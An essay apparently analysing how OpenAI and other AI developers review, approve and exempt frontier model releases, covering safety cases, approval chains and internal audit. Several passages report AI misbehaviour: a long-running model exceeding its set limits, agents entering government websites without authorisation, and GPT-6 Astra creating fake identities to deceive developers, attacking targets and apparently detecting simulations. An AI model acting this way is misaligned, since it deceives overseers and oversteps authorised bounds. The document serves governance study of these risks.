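Outside testing also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to the testers. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that safety staff need clear internal procedures for working with outside experts, and that their dismissal had left colleagues unsure of what was allowed. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them over the alleged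 mishandling of sensitive information, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. Whoever is right, a written agreement on what outside testers may see would protect both the company's secrets and the staff who answer the testers' questions.

### Deciding what risk remains and on what terms to release

After the tests, reviewers estimate the residual risk. OpenAI considers how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, given the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company has to add protections or hold the model back. The estimate is a judgement, because no formula turns test scores into a probability of catastrophe. Reviewers should therefore state their conclusion, their reasons and any disagreement among themselves.

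If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with poor safeguards, releasing another may add little danger. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in that situation, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and it remains more protective than the competitor. A review that uses this argument should separately estimate the danger the model poses and how much it adds to the existing danger, because with only the second estimate, every company could use another's release to justify its own.

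Reviewers can recommend a release on narrower terms than the product team proposed. They might limit it to vetted customers, leave out a risky tool, cap each customer's usage, or require staff to be on call to investigate alerts. Each condition should match a specific finding, because otherwise nobody will know later whether the condition can safely be lifted.

The review should also list the events that would reopen it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules commit OpenAI to reconsidering its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. Triggers work best as events that someone will notice. For example, "if customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model" is better than "if the risk changes" because the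 engineer who adds that feature will know to reopen the review, rather than everyone waiting for someone else to raise the matter.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that all three companies planned to draw out their models' full abilities, set conditions for halting development or deployment, and hoped to involve outsiders or their boards in checking compliance.

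Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, the company committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of these levels. It also extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Thresholds for AI research can require evidence very different from an ordinary test score. At OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level if it enables the company to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months, or if it is a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In late 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #193* that the company had warned in its share-offering filing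 that it might "imminently" meet this definition. Questions put to a model cannot show that a company's research has sped up fivefold, so reviewers would need records of how fast the work is going and some way to tell how much of the gain came from AI.

Voss (2026) reported in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened the requirements of its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. A review file should therefore record which version of the policy the reviewers applied, since a model that passed in March might not have passed in January.

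### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why a model is safe to release, which good test results alone don't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this coding agent is acceptably safe for business customers to use". It divides that claim into smaller ones, perhaps that customers cannot use the agent to attack other companies and that it will not damage their systems on its own. The division continues until each small claim rests on evidence a reader can inspect. If a test later turns out to be faulty, the reader can trace which claims depended on it.

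Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer might use:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- control measures would stop it from doing so
- it could cause one but can be trusted not to
- for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

Inability is the easiest of these to support with tests. Until 2025, OpenAI relied on it in the areas its framework tracked, saying that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. As models improve, developers must rely on control or trust, for which evidence is harder to get and easier to dispute.

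#### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to reinforcement learning runs, before a model is released. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the safety case should cover training that makes the model behave as intended, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and live monitoring. Developers should also check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of its activity. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

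The guidelines also call for a dissent report, in which another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, added that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise the model could pass on its faults after the company had stopped using it.

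A dissent report, in which one person is assigned to argue against the release, would also suit a release review. In an ordinary review, the people who assemble the evidence have often spent months on the model and expect it to be released. Assigning someone to argue against the release makes criticism part of that person's job, so it is easier for them to voice.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft makers can draw on long experience of how parts fail, but each new generation of AI models may behave in ways that earlier ones did not.

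#### Can a safety case stop a dangerous release?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this gap is too wide for safety cases to control how fast AI advances. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover adds that a company can create danger without deploying anything, for example if thieves steal its methods.

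Much of this argues against relying on safety cases alone to restrain AI development, and a company could accept that argument and still write them. The point about pressure applies to any release review. A safety case should put the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, so that weak evidence means no release, but tired reviewers facing a launch date may ask for proof of danger instead, which early tests seldom provide. A dissent report helps a little, but its author works for the same company. An outside assessor with full access would be a stronger check.

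### What reviews have caught and what they have missed

Testing can find a serious danger before a model's general release, as it did when OpenAI assessed Astra in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced two weeks later in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

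OpenAI acted before it had a final answer on whether its model was Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. That was sensible, because a model that might be Critical calls for much the same caution as one that is.

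The result also exposed a gap in the policy. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. It had promised to halt further development until it did, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company was still preparing the update when Astra arrived, so although the tests worked, reviewers had no finished standard for judging the safeguards.

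The clearest account of evaluations missing a problem concerns the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026. The company had designed its existing evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods. When employees began using the new model, it persisted with difficult tasks for far longer than its predecessors and sometimes went beyond the limits people had set for it. Two features of long tasks help explain why the evaluations had not revealed this. A series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, and a test that examines actions one at a time will miss it. OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering their instructions over a long session.

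During the pause in access that followed, OpenAI trained the model to hold on to instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

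This is encouraging, but it only covers failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company notes that a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. The original problem was a kind of failure nobody had seen before, and the exercise can't show how the monitor would perform on another new kind.

### Fast automated tests and slower reviews

OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often and with less training, and experts could not run a laboratory study for each one. It tests every covered model automatically and uses occasional deep dives to check that the automated results are still reliable. It also expects most releases to reuse safeguards that it has already tested. Thorough testing can also be risky when the deadline is fixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that the company has rushed evaluations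 to finish them before launch, and suggests that a safety buffer would be better than hurrying through every test.

The argument against relying on automated tests is that they measure only what their designers thought of. They can show that a new model is no worse than the last one in familiar ways, but that is little help if the new model fails in an unfamiliar way. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

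OpenAI's July account drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of event. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can foresee everything, so a company should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. This worked for the long-running model because few people had access and OpenAI could pause it. It works much less well if the first failure is large or affects people outside the company, as the Hugging Face breach did.

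The depth of a review should depend on how much the release differs from models the company has already approved. If a company makes an approved model slightly better at writing emails, the existing automated tests should be enough, because they were built for similar models. If the new version can work unsupervised for days rather than minutes, good scores on those tests are weak evidence that it is safe. That release needs new tests and an in-depth review, followed by a period of limited use, even if the product team considers it a routine update.

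### A minimum list of contents

A file with the following contents would let an approver who took no part in the testing understand and challenge the recommendation. For a small update, several entries might be a sentence long or refer to an earlier review.

| Item | Why it belongs in the review |
|---|---|
| Exact version, tools, safeguards and users | Results for one release may not hold for another |
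| Threat models, including risks left to monitoring | Nobody tests for a danger that nobody has described |
| Capability results and the elicitation methods behind them | A low score may reflect weak testing |
| Comparison with thresholds, with a safety margin and the policy version | Later testers may draw out more ability, and companies change their policies |
| Tests of the model's own behaviour over realistic lengths of time | Some failures appear only in long tasks |
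| Tests of each safeguard against a pass mark set in advance | Otherwise the company can decide afterwards that any result is good enough |
| Security of the weights and of the test environment | Thieves can remove safeguards, and testing can cause harm itself |
| Findings of outside testers, and what access they had | Insiders share blind spots and deadlines |
| Residual risk, limitations of the evidence and a dissenting view | The approver needs to know what could be wrong with the recommendation |
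| Conditions of release, each with its reason | Staff need to know when they can safely lift a condition |
| Events that reopen the review | The evidence goes out of date as the model, its uses and attackers' methods change |

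## Who approves a release, and who can overrule the decision?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a frontier model. A review body advises on the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to two officers, and Google DeepMind's gave it to internal councils.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI sets out the roles in Appendix B of its 2025 Preparedness Framework. For a release that the framework covers, the process has five steps:

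1. Staff compile the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The SAG assesses the model's dangerous abilities and the residual risk. It may ask for more tests or an independent expert's opinion.
3. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or adding safeguards or restrictions. It gives its reasons.
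4. The chief executive or delegate decides whether to go ahead, and accepts whatever residual risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from the leadership. If necessary, the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The SAG cannot hold up a release by withholding its view, which the appendix calls a "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. This rule is sensible because reviewers can always think of one more study, and a cautious group could otherwise block a release indefinitely without arguing that it was dangerous. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies, and the appendix doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board before going ahead without the group or against its advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but outsiders usually read it in the system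 card, when the model is already available.

The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and the leadership may reappoint them, so a member who argues against a release may soon need the same executive's support to stay in the group. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a SAG recommendation could reflect the chair's judgement alone rather than a majority's, and an approver who sees only the recommendation would not know which.

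The SAG has more influence over the questions that come before the release decision than over the decision itself. It approves the threat models and decides whether a model needs a deep dive and, in unclear cases, whether the framework applies. If the SAG finds that a model has reached the High level and lacks adequate safeguards, an executive who releases it anyway has to accept a risk that colleagues have described in writing. If the SAG instead finds that the same model is below High, the executive can release it without overruling the SAG.

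As with releases, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides on them. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that limit his own decisions, although the board can reverse him. The separate governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 has a somewhat stronger check on changes. The legal department oversees updates, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The company must publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

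### What the board's committee can do

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how the Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee of the board after a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its chair was Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

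The power to delay a release is more valuable than the power to reverse one. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but people may already have misused it, and the company cannot recall weights it has published. The committee can delay a release only if it learns about the problem in time. The company's leadership briefs it on "major" releases, much as the directors in 2022 relied on Altman to tell them which GPT-4 features the safety reviewers had approved. The 2024 arrangement is better because the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so its members can compare what executives tell them with what the people who did the tests tell them.

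The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware cover the committee's power to halt a release. Its authority over the rules is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI planned for the committee to approve an integrated safety framework with defined success criteria for launches. If the Preparedness Framework is meant to serve that purpose, its 2025 text gives the committee a smaller role, because the committee can review decisions but the leadership decides on amendments.

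### Has OpenAI replaced these rules?

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the latest full public account of who decides on a release. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new guidelines for training runs. In the meantime it kept using the existing thresholds, including on 1 September, when it classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks.

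Some staff, however, can now stop work in progress. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't need to find an executive first. OpenAI's September guidelines would also give senior leaders a veto over training runs, which would be a stronger check than its published rules place on releasing a model.

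### How other developers divide the power

The policies that five other developers published in 2025 range from naming two officers as approvers to not clearly naming anyone. Companies often revise these documents, so they are best read as designs from that year.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company carries out the policy. Teams wrote reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and colleagues commented on them, before the two officers decided. If they approved a release, they had to share the decision and the evidence beforehand with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval,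 after consultation with the trust, so the officers could not change the rules on their own. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a check on the chief executive only if he is willing to disagree with him. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He has the standing to refuse the chief executive, which a junior compliance manager might lack, but he also has a large personal interest in the company's success.

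Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level could go on general release only after the appropriate corporate body had found its safety case adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies were two Google DeepMind councils, one for the safety of highly advanced AI and one for responsibility and safety, and a Google council for trust and compliance. The review body made the decision, so executives could not simply set its advice aside. But an outsider could not tell from the framework which council would handle a particular model, and therefore whom to hold responsible.

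Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's. Staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) proposes "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Each owner would be responsible for reducing a risk, but it is unclear who would decide if one of them objected to a release.

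| Company and date of policy | Gathers evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can veto, delay or reverse | Receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluation and safeguards staff | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board can reverse; board and its committee can delay | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Evaluation and safeguards teams | Internal reviewers comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Each officer, if both must agree | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company proceeds |
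| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Model evaluators | Unclear | A corporate governance body | The body that decides | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff assessing the model | The same staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Board has general oversight | Internal audit and board, through general oversight |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Internal reviewers | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
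| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners may contribute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How OpenAI's chain worked in 2026

#### The Preparedness team

The disagreement over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July is partly about the word "disbanded". According to Constantin, both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. OpenAI added that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. It isn't public who ordered the change.

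Constantin worries that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. This could affect the approval chain, because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. In the 2025 framework's example, a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's monitoring, which would weaken the company's defences against every other risk. The cyber lead might reasonably regard such a model as a modest advance in hacking and leave its independence to someone else. Jain is in a position to combine the findings, and specialists who work alongside researchers may notice problems sooner than a separate team would. But if she is the only person who sees all the evidence before it reaches the SAG, a great deal depends on her noticing these combinations.

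#### The August pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them by attacking them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, but smaller runs went ahead to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and those for safety and alignment research had priority.

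Neither announcement names the person who made these decisions. Under Appendix B, the SAG would have advised on whether Astra might be Critical, and Altman or his delegate would have decided what to do. That is probably what happened, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The decision also involved interpreting the rules. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it let Astra training continue where that training met the new security requirements. This may have been reasonable, since the company had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and needed to study it. Still, someone decided that a partial halt was enough, and the power to interpret a rule can matter as much as the power to grant a waiver. A published decision naming the person who made it would have shown whether the SAG agreed.

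#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company saying training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

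Jain said OpenAI refused to approve the model because it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back for instructions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Some reports described the release as delayed and others as cancelled. Both descriptions are compatible because the refusal applied to only one version of GPT-6, and OpenAI intends to build later versions from the same base model, which will be judged separately.

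Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear from the reports whether she made it. Altman might have delegated it to her, which the framework allows, or he might have accepted her advice to hold the model back. If he delegated it, the head of safety can also stop later releases, at least while the delegation lasts. If she only advised him, she has to persuade the chief executive each time.

OpenAI announced the refusal the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. This is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI even at an awkward time. It is weaker evidence of the SAG's influence, since nobody has reported a disagreement between the group and the leadership. A harder test of the approval chain would be a case where the reviewers object and the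 chief executive wants to proceed.

OpenAI had already released an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. On the day the company confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently elsewhere. But its reasoning about this was uncertain, and it also attacked targets it had described as real. Findings like these are a reason to reopen the approval of GPT-6 Astra as well as to delay its successor, and the framework gives the SAG, the leadership and the board the authority to do so.

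### One accountable executive or a review body with a veto?

If one executive decides whether to release a model, the board knows whose judgement to question when a release goes wrong. When a committee decides, each member can blame the others, and the chief executive can blame the committee. One person can also act quickly, for example to replace a model that has a serious security flaw. An executive can consider matters outside the reviewers' expertise too, such as what hospitals lose if a useful medical model arrives three months late.

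The same executive is also responsible for revenue, which creates a conflict of interest. Constantin's article connected the July reorganisation with OpenAI's preparations for a share offering, and Jackson argues that every developer has a strong financial incentive to have the best model on the market. Delaying a release costs a company money immediately, while a dangerous release may do it no harm, because a disaster that is unlikely usually doesn't happen. An executive who approves several such releases without incident may conclude that the reviewers worry too much.

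In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati could insist on sending the model to the Deployment Safety Board because the process required the board's approval. Under the 2025 rules, a chief executive in the same position would not need to claim an exemption, because he could openly decide without the SAG. An open decision is more honest than a false claim about the lawyers and makes clear who decided, but the rules also remove the step at which Murati was able to intervene.

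However, a veto can also weaken review. If an objection will stop a launch, reviewers may object only when they are certain, whereas an adviser can more easily raise a tentative worry. Leaders may appoint people who are unlikely to use the veto. Product teams may divide a large change into small updates that don't require review. A veto therefore needs other rules to support it, including an appointment process that the leaders don't control.

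The case for a veto also depends on how the cost of blocking a safe release compares with the cost of allowing a dangerous one. Suppose blocking a safe release loses $100 million in business and allowing a dangerous one causes $5 billion in damage. Blocking would then be worthwhile on average if more than one in 51 of the blocked releases would have caused that damage. For a small update whose worst likely result is a week of bad answers, the reviewers would have to be right far more often. This favours giving reviewers a veto on releases that could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as publishing the weights of a model at the High level, and leaving the rest to executives.

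Some arrangements fall between advice and a veto. One is to require two signatures, as Anthropic's 2025 policy seems to have intended. Another would keep OpenAI's single approver but require him to send the Safety and Security Committee his written reasons, then wait three days, before overruling the SAG or deciding without it. The committee already has the authority to delay a release, and this would give it the notice it needs to do so. Urgent releases that reduce risk would be exempt.

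### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Even a well-designed veto is no use if releases go ahead without reaching the review body. Jonas Schuett, who studies risk management at AI companies, considered a way to find such failures in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022). The model he applied is common in banking and divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

- The first line consists of the people whose work creates the risk, such as researchers and product managers, who also manage it from day to day.
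- The second line consists of specialists in risk, safety and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

OpenAI's SAG fits best in the second line. Its members challenge the product team's view of a release, but the leadership appoints them, and they take part in the process that an auditor would examine. The legal and compliance reviews in OpenAI's governance framework also belong in the second line.

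An internal auditor, who would not approve releases, might take a list of every model version that went into use during the past year, including limited tests with partners, and look for the approval or exemption behind each one. This check could have found the GPT-4 test in India without relying on anyone to mention it. The auditor might also count how often the leadership had overruled the SAG. The board would want to know if that had happened nine times in ten, even if each decision looked defensible.

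Internal audit works only if the auditors are independent of the people they examine. They normally report to a committee of the board, which should also have a say in their appointment, pay and dismissal. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that such auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He described internal audit as ordinary good practice in other industries, but one that AI developers did not seem to be following.

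Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last is a particular problem in AI. An auditor can easily confirm that experts spent two days attacking a safeguard, but it takes another expert to see that two days was too short. People with that expertise are scarce, and many of them already work on the models.

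The record in banking is also discouraging, because many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found that the first line had incentives to take risks, the second lacked independence and expertise, and internal auditors assessed risks poorly. All of these problems could easily recur at an AI company under pressure to meet a launch date. Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating external auditors and regulators as a fourth line, working closely with the internal auditors.

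OpenAI has begun to bring in outsiders who could do part of this work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot includes a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Assessors on site can see much more than a reader of the system card. They don't depend on OpenAI's leadership for promotion, although they do depend on the company for access.

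Jackson would go further and let governments decide whether frontier models are safe enough to release, because a company that makes the right decision once may not do so again, and its competitors may never do so. A government veto would avoid the problem of executives choosing their own reviewers, but officials would need enough expertise to judge evidence that even OpenAI's staff find difficult to assess. The veto would also have to cover models that nobody plans to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

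## Which models can skip review, and who decides?

Someone has to decide whether the review policy applies to a release before anyone can approve or veto it. In unclear cases, OpenAI's 2025 framework assigns this decision to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and Anthropic's policy assigns it to a single officer. Both arrangements depend on someone noticing that the case is unclear.

### How OpenAI draws the line

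OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a High or Critical capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk.

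The framework gives four examples of deployments that it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only employees use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
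- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) whose abilities have risen significantly and unexpectedly

OpenAI does not give a number for "plausible chance". Suppose its testers estimate a 5% chance that a new coding model has reached the High threshold for cyberattacks. Applying the framework in good faith, one manager might call that chance plausible because the harm would be so severe, while another might call it remote. A company that wanted consistent answers could set a figure, or at least require the decision-maker to write down their estimate.

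A more practical problem is that OpenAI requires its automated evaluations for covered models, but whether a model is covered depends on its abilities, which the evaluations measure. This matters mainly for small updates, because everyone expects to test a major new model. An update can make a model unexpectedly more capable, so the fourth example works only if someone tests updates that appear to be out of scope.

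OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 offers a partial remedy. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, separate from a full risk assessment, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Requiring a short automated screen of every update would be firmer, and it would take little work compared with a full review.

Although the wording hasn't changed since 2025, advances in OpenAI's models have also changed which ones can skip review. In early 2025 the company could still point to its models' limited capabilities, but by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Limited capability is therefore a less common reason for exempting a new model. More often, OpenAI will have to argue that an existing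 Safeguards Report applies to the new release, which requires someone to read the old report closely.

### Updates and smaller copies

OpenAI presumes that distilled, compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below High need no additional safety measures. This is reasonable for most smaller copies, which tend to be somewhat weaker than the original. It is less safe for fine-tuned versions, because companies often use fine-tuning to teach a model something new.

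The presumption no longer applies if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly, but OpenAI doesn't specify which model to compare the new one with. Suppose the last fully evaluated version completed 48 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a score of 60 suggests that a model may have reached High. The company then releases four updates, each completing three more tasks than the one before. No single increase looks significant, but the fourth update reaches 60. Staff should therefore compare each update with the last fully evaluated version. If they compare it with the previous release, small increases can add up to a significant one without prompting a full evaluation.

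The presumption covers only models derived from an original below High. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, so the presumption does not cover a compressed version of it, even if the compression is routine. The company could still argue that Astra's safeguards carry over to the smaller model, but it would have to make that argument for the particular release.

### Who notices that a case is unclear?

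The SAG is a sensible choice to make the final decision in ambiguous cases, because it sees the technical evidence and does not run the product. But the framework does not specify who decides whether a case is ambiguous enough to send to the SAG. A product manager may mistakenly feel sure that an update is minor, and so see no reason to ask.

It is also unclear how final the SAG's determination is, because the leadership can act without the group. The best reading is probably that the SAG decides whether the framework applies and the chief executive decides whether to release the model. But a chief executive who disagreed with the SAG about scope could find some support for overruling it.

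Any employee can also help catch mistakes by reporting a possible breach of the framework or asking for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendations. But a release that skipped review has no results or recommendations to summarise, so an employee would need to know about the release before they could question it.

A simple fix would be to send the SAG's chair a weekly list of every update that staff had treated as out of scope, with a one-sentence explanation for each. The chair could then request a review of the doubtful ones. This would take less than an hour most weeks, and product teams would no longer be the only ones deciding which updates are obviously out of scope.

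### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its main safety report from the release of any particular model. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a set date, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

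Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one when it deploys a new model internally and that deployment could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish from when it determines that a model meets either condition, so a slow internal debate postpones the deadline.

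Anthropic must always include an internal model in a Risk Report if the model carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research, however capable the company judges it to be. This rule is easier to apply than the "significantly more capable" test, because an engineer can see whether a model is doing such research. Anthropic must also discuss whether its past decisions to deploy covered models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

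Another way to handle a doubtful case is to follow the rule anyway, which can make sense when deciding whether it applies takes nearly as much work. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written argument about misalignment risks once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

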